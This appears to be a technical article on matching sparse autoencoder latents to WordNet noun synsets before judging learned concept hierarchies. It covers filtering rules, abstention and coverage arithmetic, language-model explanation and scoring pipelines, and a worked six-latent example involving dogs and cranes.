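# Mapping Sparse Autoencoder Latents onto WordNet Synsets Before Comparing Hierarchies

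## Latents, synsets and the step that joins them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, often a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can name. Each part is a *latent*, a unit that fires on some inputs but is zero on most. Researchers also call latents "features" or "neurons", and the full set that one autoencoder learns is its *dictionary*. WordNet is a lexical database of English, begun at Princeton University in the 1980s, in which lexicographers grouped words by meaning and linked each meaning to more general ones.

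Several research groups now arrange latents in hierarchies, with general latents above specific ones. WordNet is an obvious standard for judging these hierarchies, because people built it by hand, without reference to any neural network. But the two structures have no nodes in common, so researchers have to match each latent to a WordNet entry before comparing them, and a wrong match can change the result.

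### What a sparse autoencoder computes

At a given layer, a language model holds a vector of numbers, *x*, for each token (a word or piece of a word) of the text it is processing. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns this vector into a list of latent activations. In the notation of Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W^e (x - b)\big)$$

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of the original vector from that list:

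$$\hat{x} = W^d f(x) + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W^e$ and $W^d$ and the vector $b$. The function $\sigma$ makes every activation zero or positive and sets nearly all of them to zero; the common TopK version keeps the *k* largest values and discards the rest. Training penalises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives a general form of the objective that adds a penalty for activations that are not sparse.

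It helps to write the decoder latent by latent:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$, the *i*-th column of $W^d$, is the decoder direction of latent *i*, the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. The evidence for a latent's meaning is therefore of two kinds: the inputs on which $f_i(x)$ is above zero and the direction $d_i$. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 6,144 latents on image embeddings of 768 numbers each, and allowed 64 latents, about one percent, to fire on any one image.

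The equations neither name the latents nor put them in order. Swapping two columns of the decoder and the matching rows of the encoder does not change the reconstruction. Names come afterwards, usually from a language model that reads the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short *explanation* of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any such explanation as a hypothesis to be tested on inputs that its writer has not seen.

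### Where latent hierarchies come from

A flat list of several thousand latents is hard to search, and changing a model's behaviour may require finding and adjusting many related latents one at a time. A flat list also ignores how concepts are related. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give the example of corgis and greyhounds, which a standard dictionary represents separately even though both are dogs. Larger dictionaries also tend towards feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, interpret this as a sign that the model's own concepts form a hierarchy.

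Some architectures build the hierarchy in. Muchane and colleagues attach a small second autoencoder to each top-level latent and run it only when that latent fires. For example, a latent for marriage has latents for divorce and engagement beneath it. Luo and colleagues jointly train a series of autoencoders of increasing size and link latents in each one to parents in the next smaller autoencoder. Tree SAE keeps a single dictionary and silences a child latent whenever its parent is silent. All three designs allow a latent at most one parent, whereas Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, use the data to determine whether a latent has zero, one or several parents.

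Other researchers infer the graph from co-activation after training. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) do this for a vision model. They take latent *j*'s total activation over a set of image patches and compute the share that falls on patches where latent *i* also fires. If the share passes a threshold, *i* becomes a parent of *j*.

Neither route guarantees that the links are meaningful. Cao and colleagues found a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" that passed the co-activation test as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". Grandien and colleagues trained Muchane and colleagues' architecture on image data. They found that children fired consistently with their parents, as the design requires, but were typically more abstract than the parents or had no clear meaning. Muchane and colleagues had reported sensible hierarchies from a language model,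 Gemma 2-2B, so the problem Grandien and colleagues found may be specific to images. Even so, results like these are a good reason to check the links against something outside the autoencoder.

### What WordNet contains

The basic unit of WordNet is the *synset*, an entry for one meaning. It lists the words that can express that meaning (its lemmas), a short definition (the gloss) and often an example sentence. *Automatic Part-of-Speech Tagging of Arabic-English Dictionary Senses through WordNet* (2026) describes the database file, in which each record opens with an identifier and includes a letter for the part of speech, the words, pointers to other synsets and the gloss. The identifier is the record's position in the file, counted in bytes. It can change between releases, so a mapping that does not name its WordNet version is hard to reuse. All synsets and counts below are from version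 3.0.

WordNet's statistics page for that version, *wnstats*, lists 155,287 distinct words and phrases in 117,659 synsets, of which 82,115 are noun synsets. *Geometry-Aware Hyperbolic Residual-Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same number for the noun hierarchy extracted with NLTK, a Python library.

A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. "Crane" is in one synset for the wading bird, another for the lifting machine, and others for two American writers and a constellation. Only 15,935 of the 117,798 nouns in WordNet, or 13.5 percent, have more than one sense, and those average 2.79 senses. That share probably understates the difficulty for latents, because many of them fire on everyday words. Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, cite a common claim in the psychology of concepts that the words people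 use first, such as "apple" rather than "fruit" or "Granny Smith", tend to be shorter and have more senses.

Noun synsets form a hierarchy through *hypernym* links. A hypernym is a more general synset directly above another, as canine is above dog and carnivore is above canine. A synset one or more steps above another is its ancestor, and the two have an *ancestor relation*. The *lowest common hypernym* of a set of synsets is the most specific synset at or above all of them. For dog and cat, it is carnivore.

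Hypernym links hold between meanings. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) defines hypernymy as a relation between words, which is a common shorthand. But "crane" can mean a bird or a lifting machine, and "a crane is a bird" is true only in the first sense.

A synset can also have more than one hypernym. Dog has two, canine and domestic animal, and the path through domestic animal skips carnivore and mammal and rejoins the other path at animal. The noun hierarchy is therefore a directed acyclic graph (a network of one-way links without loops), not a tree. Researchers who need a tree have to cut links. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) does so by keeping, for each synset, the hypernym farthest from the root. For dog, this rule keeps canine and drops domestic animal. If a learned hierarchy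 then placed a latent for domestic animals above a latent for dogs, that link would count as wrong, even though the full WordNet contains it.

### From two graphs to one score

A comparison between a latent hierarchy and WordNet takes four steps.

1. Select the latents and the synsets that will take part. A latent that fires on commas has no place in a noun hierarchy.
2. Score each selected latent against each selected synset. The result is an *association matrix*, with one row per latent and one column per synset. The scores may come from a written explanation of the latent, from the words it fires on or from its decoder direction.
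3. Assign each latent a synset on the basis of its row, or leave it without one if nothing fits well enough (*abstention*).
4. Compare the learned links with WordNet's ancestor relations and express the result as an *agreement score*.

The largest dictionary in the main experiments of Luo and colleagues has 16,384 latents. Scoring all of them against every noun synset would produce a matrix of about 1.35 billion entries (calculated here, not reported in the paper).

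The fourth step can't be defined without the third. In one of the trees that Luo and colleagues present, latent 1059 is the parent of latent 4015. WordNet has no nodes with those numbers, so the claim that it places one above the other is true or false only once an assignment *s* maps latents to synsets. A learned link from parent *p* to child *c* then agrees with WordNet if *s(p)* is an ancestor of *s(c)*. This condition depends on the synsets assigned to both latents, so one wrong synset can affect every link that its latent has.

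One can compare the two graphs by shape alone, without assigning latents to synsets. For instance, most of the methods that Grandien and colleagues tested produced hierarchies of about two levels, whereas the longest path from dog to WordNet's root, entity, has thirteen steps. But a graph's shape doesn't show what its nodes mean. Randomly shuffling the latents among the positions in the learned graph would leave its depth and number of links unchanged, even though most of its parent-child pairs would no longer make sense.

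Even a good label does not settle which synset a latent should map to. Human annotators described latent 1059 as covering science, technology and research, and latent 4015 as covering scientific disciplines. No single synset covers the first description, so whoever runs the comparison must choose one of the three topics, use a much more general synset or assign none. The right level of generality is often unclear even for a plain object. Hollink and colleagues point out that a picture of a golden delicious also shows an apple and a fruit, and that concept hierarchies generally do not indicate which of these correct answers is best.

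The literature has no standard procedure for assigning latents to synsets, and most papers on latent hierarchies do not treat it as a step. Grandien and colleagues, who complain of "no agreed-upon requirements" for such hierarchies, assume that a mapping from latents to concepts exists and drop the distinction between the two to simplify their notation. They come close to a WordNet comparison in an appendix, where they test some of their measures on the class hierarchy of ImageNet-1k, an image collection whose classes are WordNet synsets. In 94 percent of the parent-child pairs, the child scored as more specific than the parent, as it should. But they used class membership in place of latent activations, so every "latent" had the correct synset from the start.

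Other groups avoid the problem in different ways. Luo and colleagues evaluate their links using co-activation and a language model's judgments. Wittenmayer and colleagues match latents against a large vocabulary of text labels and use the parent-child links to refine the choice, which yields a name such as "crane" without specifying which sense of the word applies. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) orders 269,580 latents from 36 autoencoders by the tokens they fire on. It counts two latents as a hypernym pair if a description of the upper latent fits the lower latent's tokens and a description of the lower latent does not fit the upper's remaining tokens. No published study appears to run all four steps on a learned hierarchy and also report how often its assignments are wrong. Conclusions about the whole pipeline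 therefore rest on studies of single steps and on calculation.

### Six latents

The following invented example has only six latents, so it can be worked through by hand. The table lists every word each latent fires on, and the arrows point from a synset to its hypernym.

| Latent | Fires on | Position of the words in WordNet 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | wolf, fox, bear, lion | wolf → canine → carnivore; fox → canine → carnivore; bear → carnivore; lion → big cat → feline → carnivore |
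| L2 | dog, dogs | dog → canine → carnivore; dog → domestic animal → animal |
| L3 | cat, cats | cat → feline → carnivore |
| L4 | poodle, beagle, terrier | poodle → dog; beagle → hound → hunting dog → dog; terrier → hunting dog → dog |
| L5 | crane, as bird and as machine | crane (bird) → wading bird → aquatic bird → bird; crane (machine) → lifting device → device |
| L6 | bird, sparrow, heron | bird → vertebrate; sparrow → oscine → passerine → bird; heron → wading bird → aquatic bird → bird |

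The learned hierarchy links L1 to L2, L1 to L3, L2 to L4, and L6 to L5. L1 looks like a latent for carnivores, but it does not fire on "dog" and "cat". L2 and L3 fire instead, a pattern called absorption. No parent in the example fires on any of the same words as its child. A graph inferred from token-by-token co-activation therefore could not contain these links, but the method of Luo and colleagues could produce them because, by default, it chooses parents by the similarity of encoder vectors.

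The lowest common hypernym of L1's four words is carnivore, an ancestor of both dog and cat, so the links from L1 to L2 and from L1 to L3 agree with WordNet.

The link from L2 to L4 fails if L4 is assigned the lowest common hypernym of poodle, beagle and terrier. That hypernym is dog, which L2 already has, and no synset is its own ancestor. Yet a person would call the link correct, since all three breeds are kinds of dog. The link passes if L4 is assigned terrier instead, but terrier is the wrong synset for a latent that also fires on "poodle" and "beagle".

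The link from L6 to L5 agrees with WordNet if "crane" means the bird, which lies three steps below bird, but fails if it means the machine, which lies under lifting device. Using the lowest common hypernym of the two senses does not help, because that synset is whole, which is so general that it covers both living things and artifacts.

The same four links therefore score two out of four if L4 is mapped to dog and L5 to the machine, and four out of four if L4 is mapped to terrier and L5 to the bird. The higher score depends partly on mapping L4 to terrier, which is the worse synset for it.

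## Choosing which latents and which synsets to map

All six latents in the example fire on common nouns that have WordNet entries. A real dictionary also contains latents that never fire, latents that fire almost everywhere, and latents that track a letter or a position in the text. WordNet has thousands of synsets that no latent is likely to match. Whoever runs the comparison has to cut both lists before matching, and the cuts determine which learned links the final score can cover.

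### Filtering the latents

Dead latents, which never fire on the sample, are the easiest to remove because they have no activations to match. Co-activation estimates are unreliable for latents that fire very rarely, so Grandien and colleagues discarded any latent that was active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 samples. In text, a threshold like this disproportionately removes latents for specific concepts. If "poodle" appeared once in a million tokens, a latent for it would need about 20 million tokens to fire 20 times. It is better to enlarge the sample than to lose these latents, which form the bottom of the hierarchy.

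Dense latents are at the other extreme. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. The paper sorts the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into classes, several of which no noun synset could describe. Some latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others make the next token more or less likely to begin with a particular letter. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports similar latents in GPT-2 small. The two densest fire on about 40 and 35 percent of tokens, one more strongly late in the context and the other more strongly early.

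A density cutoff alone misses most of the spelling latents. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 114 latents tied to an initial character, and only 21 of them were dense. A 10 percent cutoff would leave the other 93 in place, so it is worth testing for spelling and position directly:

- **Spelling:** list the 100 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most. Flag the latent if at least 90 percent of either list starts with the same character.
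- **Position:** correlate the model's activation along the decoder direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Flag the latent if the rank correlation is stronger than 0.4 in either direction.

Syntactic latents are harder to filter out. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) picks out a group of latents for each part of speech and tests them on new text. Most groups fired on their own category with recall of 0.95 or higher, but they also fired on other categories to varying degrees. A part-of-speech test will therefore let some syntactic latents through and remove some latents that have a real topic.

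Density filters remove meaningful latents too. In the middle layers, Sun and colleagues found dense latents that seem to follow whatever a passage is about. One pair appeared to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, they steered the model along such directions and used a language model to judge which latent of the pair the resulting text resembled. For the eleven best-performing pairs, 2 to 5 percent of cases were judged unclear when the judge was given examples from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. No single synset fits a latent whose topic changes with the document, so it is reasonable to drop these latents here.

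The loss at the top of the hierarchy is more serious. A latent for WordNet's root, entity, would have to fire on every noun, and nouns make up well over a tenth of ordinary English text. A 10 percent cutoff would remove any such latent, so the most general synsets could not be matched.

### Filtering the synsets

Most comparisons should probably keep to nouns. In *Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations*, Zhang, Bouma and Bos (2024) encoded each WordNet concept by its place in the hierarchy and had to treat each part of speech differently. Every noun synset except *entity* has a hypernym, so the nouns form one connected hierarchy. The verb hierarchy is much flatter and has many separate top nodes. WordNet arranges adjectives around central "head" adjectives, and several adverbs have no links to other synsets.

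Zhang and colleagues connected WordNet's verb hierarchies to its noun hierarchy by placing verbs that lack a hypernym under related nouns, such as "get rid of" under "removal". WordNet records that such words are related, but not that one is a kind of the other. A learned link that matched one of these added links would therefore agree with their extension, not with WordNet. Using only noun synsets avoids this problem but excludes 30 percent of WordNet's synsets and leaves many latents for actions and qualities without a good match.

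The WordNet version should match that of any sense-labelled text that will later help with the mapping. Zhang and colleagues use WordNet 3.0 because their annotated corpus does. Storing synsets by number is also safer than storing them by name. The usual names combine a word, a part of speech and a sense number, so one synset can have several names, such as beverage.n.01 and drink.n.03. If one annotator wrote the first name and another the second, a program comparing the strings would count a disagreement.

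Tokenizers also limit the choice of synsets, because they keep common words whole but split many rarer ones, and a latent may then fire on only one of the pieces. To address this, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) require a minimum number of unsplit words per synset. If the words of a synset's descendants count towards the minimum, a general synset such as animal passes easily, while a specific one such as poodle may fail. The rule therefore removes more of WordNet's specific synsets, and how many it removes depends on the tokenizer.

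WordNet's sense distinctions may also be finer than a latent's. For example, WordNet has separate synsets for a school as an institution and as a building. If a latent fires on "school" in both senses, choosing either synset is arbitrary, and merging them would avoid the choice. But the institution is under group and the building is under artifact, so the merged node would have ancestors in both branches, and more learned links would count as correct. Merging can even create a loop. If one of the merged synsets is an ancestor of the other with a third synset between them, the third ends up both above and below the merged node. A cautious rule is to merge only senses that share a direct hypernym, and to publish the list of merges.

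Limiting synsets to a depth range excludes very general ones such as whole, but a synset can have more than one depth because WordNet allows multiple hypernyms. Dog is 13 steps below entity by the longest path and 8 by the shortest, which runs through domestic animal. Canine has only one path, which is 12 steps long. A rule that kept synsets at least 9 steps below entity by the shortest path would therefore keep canine but drop dog, even though dog is more specific.

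### Dog, canine or animal

A clean list of synsets does not determine how general a latent is. The inputs that activate L2, the dog latent in the example, fit dog, canine and animal equally well. The inputs that don't activate it help somewhat. If L2 does not activate on "wolf", canine looks too broad. But absorption weakens this inference. L1 does not activate on "dog", even though carnivore is still the natural synset for it.

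When several synsets on one path fit a latent equally well, one could choose the synset at what the psychologist Eleanor Rosch called the *basic level*. Hollink and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which Rosch and her co-workers found that people handle this level of a hierarchy faster and more accurately than the levels above and below it. For example, people confirm that something is a chair more quickly than that it is furniture. They also list many more properties for "car" than for "vehicle", but few extra ones for "sports car".

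Few synsets have the labels this rule needs. Hollink and colleagues had two annotators label 518 noun synsets for hand tools, edible fruit and musical instruments, about 0.6 percent of WordNet's nouns. The annotators agreed on 453 of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In one disagreement, one annotator put berry at the basic level, while the other chose strawberry and blackberry.

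A classifier trained on the agreed labels worked well within a domain but poorly on a new one, where its kappa against the human labels fell to between 0.27 and 0.40. Scaling the structural measurements, such as a synset's depth and the number of synsets below it, by their average in each domain raised kappa to between 0.37 and 0.74. The need for scaling is another reason to distrust a single depth range for all of WordNet, since the basic level lies at different depths in different branches.

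In Hollink and colleagues' scheme, a path from the root to the bottom contains at most one basic-level synset, so no basic-level synset is an ancestor of another. If every latent were mapped to a basic-level synset, no learned link could agree with WordNet, and the score would be zero regardless of what the autoencoder had learned. A test of hierarchy therefore cannot use the basic level as its general mapping rule, although the basic level can still settle a tie for a single latent.

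### Leaving latents without a synset

Some latents pass every filter but match no synset well. A method that always takes the highest-scoring synset will still assign one to each of them, and the list of assignments will not show which entries are poor matches.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a forced choice in *TaxoSAE*, where they trained a stack of autoencoders to follow a small animal taxonomy, with a designated latent for each of 18 animals, 6 groups above them and 2 broader groups at the top. When a question concerns an animal outside the training set, every choice at the bottom level is wrong, but the higher levels can still be right. For example, questions about beetles activated the insect latent although the training set contained honeybees but no beetles. Assigning a more general synset is therefore sometimes a sensible alternative to abstaining. This evidence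 applies only partly to ordinary autoencoders, because Guo and colleagues trained their latents on the taxonomy and fine-tuned the language model on questions about it.

A mapping that can leave latents unmatched needs a threshold for accepting a match. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find sub-concepts in image models and matched them to a bank of known concepts. They accepted a match only if its ROC-AUC, a measure of how well the sub-concept separates images with the known concept from images without it, was above 0.7 (chance is 0.5). They left unmatched sub-concepts out of the evaluation, so their average ROC-AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 on five datasets cover only the matched ones.

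A threshold tied to accuracy is easier to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports the largest share of queries that a method can answer while at least 90 percent of its top answers are correct. For a WordNet mapping, one could rank latents by the strength of their best match, have people judge a sample of the matches, and set the threshold where mapping accuracy falls to 90 percent. The share of latents above the threshold is the mapping's *coverage*.

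Coverage of links falls much faster than coverage of latents, because a link needs a synset at both ends. If a share *m* of latents has a synset, and whether the parent has one is independent of whether the child does, the share of links that can receive a score is

$$m \times m = m^2$$

A link can be scored only if both of its latents have a synset, so mapping 40 percent of latents covers 16 percent of links (0.4 × 0.4). Scoring half of the links would require a synset for 71 percent of latents. The graph that Grandien and colleagues built from a standard TopK autoencoder had about 2,120 latents and 3,011 links. At 40 percent coverage, 848 of those latents would have a synset and about 482 links could be scored (calculated here, not reported in the paper). Those 848 are 14 percent of the full dictionary of 6,144 latents, most of which never entered the graph.

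Real mappings could violate the independence assumption, making link coverage higher or lower than it predicts. The same graph had only about 225 parents, with 13 children each on average, so leaving one parent unmapped removes about 13 links. Suppose that parents are harder to map because they are more general, and only 20 percent of them receive a synset. To reach 40 percent coverage overall, about 42 percent of the remaining latents must then receive one, and link coverage drops to roughly 8 percent.

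Coverage can also exceed 16 percent when the mapped latents cluster, but the scored links are then a skewed sample. In an invented dictionary, 30 percent of latents stand for concrete things such as animals and tools, and 70 percent for abstract or mixed topics. The mapping finds a synset for 90 percent of the concrete latents and 18.6 percent of the others, which again comes to 40 percent overall. Links join only latents of the same kind, with 30 percent of links between concrete latents and 70 percent between the others.

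| | Share of all links | Share with a synset at both ends | Share of scored links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 30% | 81% | 91% |
| Abstract or mixed | 70% | 3.4% | 9% |

About 27 percent of links now receive a score, compared with 16 percent, but nine in ten of the scored links come from the concrete part of the dictionary, where WordNet's hierarchy is clearest. The agreement score would provide very little information about the rest of the dictionary. Forcing a synset onto every latent would only replace missing links with unreliable ones. Reporting coverage separately for different kinds of latent would at least show this skew.

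### What to fix before scoring

Three density cutoffs, two rules on parts of speech, two on merging senses and three depth ranges already give 36 possible scores for the same hierarchy. Choosing among them after seeing the results can make the hierarchy look better than it is, so the settings should be written down beforehand. Coverage depends on the mapping and can't be set in advance, but a minimum can be set in advance and checked before comparing any links with WordNet.

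| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| WordNet version | Release number and numeric synset identifiers |
| Part of speech | Nouns only, or the links added to connect other parts of speech |
| Latent filters | Activation floor and sample size, density cutoff, tests for spelling, position and syntax, and the number of latents each removes |
| Synset filters | Tokenizer and minimum number of unsplit words, merged senses, depth range and the path used to measure it |
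| Choice of level | Rule for choosing among synsets on the same path |
| Abstention | Threshold, and whether a more general synset may replace a poor match |
| Coverage of latents | Share with a synset, both of the learned graph and of the full dictionary |
| Coverage of edges | Share of learned links with a synset at both ends, and the minimum needed to report a score |

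## Assigning synsets through written explanations of latents

Once the lists of latents and synsets are fixed, each latent needs a synset. One way to assign it is to have a language model write an explanation of the latent, then find the synset that best fits the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, already has explanations for several large dictionaries. However, the explanation may misdescribe the latent, and because it is free text, the second step may match it to the wrong synset.

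### Writing the explanation

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source pipeline for writing explanations of latents. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model in passages of 256 tokens and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then chose 40 snippets of 32 tokens, highlighted the tokens on which it fired and listed the strength of each activation. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a short description of what the snippets had in common.

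The choice of text affects which latents get an explanation, because a latent that looks dead on one sample may fire on another. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent never fired on the web sample. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1 percent never fired.

The choice of snippets matters even more for a WordNet mapping. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest activations lead to short, specific explanations that miss much of what else activates the latent. Snippets from the whole activation range give explanations that cover more of its activations but are sometimes too broad to be useful. Suppose L4, the latent for "poodle", "beagle" and "terrier" in the six-latent example, fires most strongly on "poodle". The strongest snippets would all mention poodles, and the explanation would point to the synset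 poodle. Snippets from the whole range would include the other two breeds and lead to "dog breeds", or perhaps just "animals". Sampling the whole range is the better default because it gives the explainer all three words, but a later step then has to catch labels that are too broad.

In these experiments, explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger explainer, did not score much higher than Llama's, and both resembled those written by a person.

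### Scoring the explanation

To score an explanation, a second language model (the scorer) reads it and tries to tell where the latent fires in other text. Paulo and colleagues compared several versions of this test. They also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted 700 passages, and correlated these ratings with the automatic scores. The costs below assume Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, except for embedding, which uses a much smaller model.

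| Score | What the scorer does | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decides whether a whole passage activates the latent | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | Predicts the strength of the activation at every token | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
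| Surprisal | Measures whether the explanation makes activating passages easier to predict | 0.34 | Not reported |
| Embedding | Compares a vector for the explanation with a vector for each passage | 0.32 | About $50 |

Detection and fuzzing take little enough compute to run on a whole dictionary, and they reveal different mistakes. An explanation that lists the right words but omits their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Simulation, the older standard, mostly measures the same thing as fuzzing, because a sparse latent is zero on almost every token and the main difficulty is finding the few tokens where it is active.

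Intervention scoring tests what the latent does to the model's output. The experimenter strengthens the latent while the model writes, and the scorer judges whether the resulting text makes the explanation more likely:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the explanation, $x$ is a prompt, $i$ is a continuation generated with the intervention and $g$ is one generated without it. A strong enough intervention makes almost any latent's effect easy to describe, so scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength.

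Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Its detection score is 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Such a latent might be assigned the synset "reputation" based on its output. But a mapping should record whether each assignment is based on inputs or outputs, since a hierarchy built from co-activation depends on the inputs on which latents fire.

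### What a good score leaves open

A high detection score is weak evidence that a label is at the right level of generality. Suppose that L2, the latent for "dog" and "dogs", fires in one of every 10,000 passages, and that one passage in 100 mentions some animal. A test uses 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones. The explanation "animals" matches all the activating passages and about one of the others, for an accuracy of 99.5 percent. The correct explanation, "dogs", scores 100 percent. Yet in the full corpus, L2 fires on only one in 100 of the passages that match "animals".

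Harder non-activating passages would expose the difference. If half of them mentioned wolves, cats or horses, the accuracy of "animals" would fall to 75 percent. WordNet can supply such passages through the siblings of a candidate synset (the other synsets directly below its hypernym). Paulo and colleagues also suggest improving how non-activating examples are selected.

Absorption complicates this remedy because passages about dogs would count against carnivore, even though carnivore is the right synset for L1. The tester should therefore leave out passages where a more specific latent may be firing in place of the one being tested.

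Word senses raise a similar problem. Few random passages contain the word "crane", so the explanation "the word 'crane'" could score highly for a latent that fires only on the bird. To detect the mistake, the test has to include passages that use "crane" to mean the machine.

A good score also doesn't prove that the model has learned the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studies language models without any training. Even an untrained model gives each word its own vector, so a latent for the word "dog" could arise in a model that has learned nothing about dogs. Paulo and colleagues also cite Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) for the finding that scores based on inputs do not reliably predict the effect of changing a neuron's activation.

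### Linking the explanation to a synset

Even an explanation with a good score is a phrase, and most phrases have no entry in WordNet. The studies discussed here don't link explanations to synsets, so that step has to be worked out by example. Suppose the explainer writes "names of dog breeds" for L4 and "the word 'crane', for the bird or the machine" for L5.

The simplest method looks up the words of the explanation among WordNet's lemmas. It takes little computation and is easy to check, but someone has to decide which word to use. In "names of dog breeds", the main noun is "names", which leads to a synset for a unit of language. "Breeds" leads to a synset under "group", because WordNet treats a breed as a group of animals. "Dog" is the best of the three, but it has seven noun senses, including a frankfurter and a metal support for logs in a fireplace. Always taking the first sense works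 for "dog", but for "crane" it gives the American writer Stephen Crane, whom WordNet 3.0 lists first.

Removing stock openings such as "names of", "references to" and "the word" would prevent some of these errors, but it would not help with an explanation like "animals kept as companions", whose meaning depends on the whole phrase.

A second method turns the explanation and every gloss into vectors and picks the gloss most similar to the explanation. This needs no shared words, and it compares senses directly. But for L5, each crane gloss matches half of the explanation, so the method returns whichever scores slightly higher and hides the latent's other meaning. For L4, the glosses of dog, beagle and terrier all mention breeds, so the method might pick a single breed instead of dog. Similarity of meaning also does not distinguish "the same as" from "a kind of", and a hierarchy depends on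 that distinction.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this method is weak. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, embedding scores had the lowest correlation with human ratings, and replacing a 400-million-parameter embedding model with a 7-billion-parameter one did not significantly improve the scores. But they compared explanations with passages, and glosses may be easier to match.

A language model that chooses from a short list can use the explanation, the glosses and the hierarchy together. A workable procedure has four steps:

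1. Collect candidates: all noun senses of the words in the explanation and of the words on which the latent fires, their hypernyms up to three steps above, and the 20 synsets whose glosses are closest to the explanation.
2. Show the model each candidate's lemmas, gloss and hypernyms, together with the explanation, some activating passages and the option "none".
3. Ask twice, with the candidates in a different order each time, and keep the answer only if it stays the same.
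4. Repeat the detection and fuzzing tests with the synset's lemmas and gloss in place of the explanation. A sharp drop in the score means that the link has lost part of the meaning.

For L4, the list would contain dog, hunting dog, the three breeds and several more general synsets. WordNet has no synset for dog breeds as distinct from dogs, so the best answer is dog, the lowest common hypernym of the three breeds. The fourth step would still show a drop, because the synset's text leads the scorer to accept passages containing the word "dog", on which L4 does not activate.

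For L5, the model should answer "none" if it is allowed to name only one synset. If it is allowed to name several, it should return both crane synsets and leave the decision to the stage that resolves many-to-many matches.

Whatever the method, errors in explaining latents compound with errors in linking those explanations to synsets. If 80 percent of explanations are right and the linker handles 90 percent of those correctly, mapping accuracy is about 72 percent, or slightly higher if some wrong explanations happen to lead to the right synset.

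### How often explanations are wrong

A "none" option works only if the language model uses it when it should. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Haiku 5.5 received 30 tokens that activated a latent and 30 that did not. The second group matched the first in length, frequency and whether the tokens were English words. The model had to write a rule of at most 20 words or answer "no clear pattern". In a separate query, the model received only the rule and new tokens, and picked out the tokens that satisfied the rule.

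The model wrote a rule for 79 percent of randomly drawn latents, but only 26 percent of latents passed the test on new tokens. The wording leaves open whether the second figure refers to all the latents or only to those with a rule, but the breakdown of the sample settles the matter:

| Position of the latent | Latents drawn | Share that passed | Number that passed (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
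| Below another latent, with none below it | 78 | 33% | 26 |
| Neither above nor below another | 64 | 20% | 13 |
| Above at least one other latent | 8 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 150 | 26% | 39 |

The 26 percent therefore refers to all 150 latents. Of the roughly 118 that received a rule, about a third passed. The language model abstained on only 21 percent of latents, although 74 percent had no rule that worked, so a mapping cannot rely on the model's abstentions alone to identify latents that should get no synset.

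These figures do not apply directly to other dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues had already removed dense latents and those that fired on fewer than 30 training tokens. They also showed the language model single tokens without surrounding text, which hides any pattern that depends on context. More latents might receive a rule that works if the model saw whole passages.

The pass mark also favors broad rules over narrow ones. A rule needed a balanced accuracy of 0.75, which is the average of the share of activating tokens it matches and the share of other tokens it excludes. Even a rule that never matches a wrong token must therefore match half of the activating ones. The rule "poodles" would fail for L4 if the latent's three words were equally common, since it would match only a third of the activating tokens and score 0.67. The rule "animals" would pass easily for L2, because few of the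 other tokens would name animals. The test can therefore fail a rule that leads close to the right synset and pass one that leads to a synset that is far too general.

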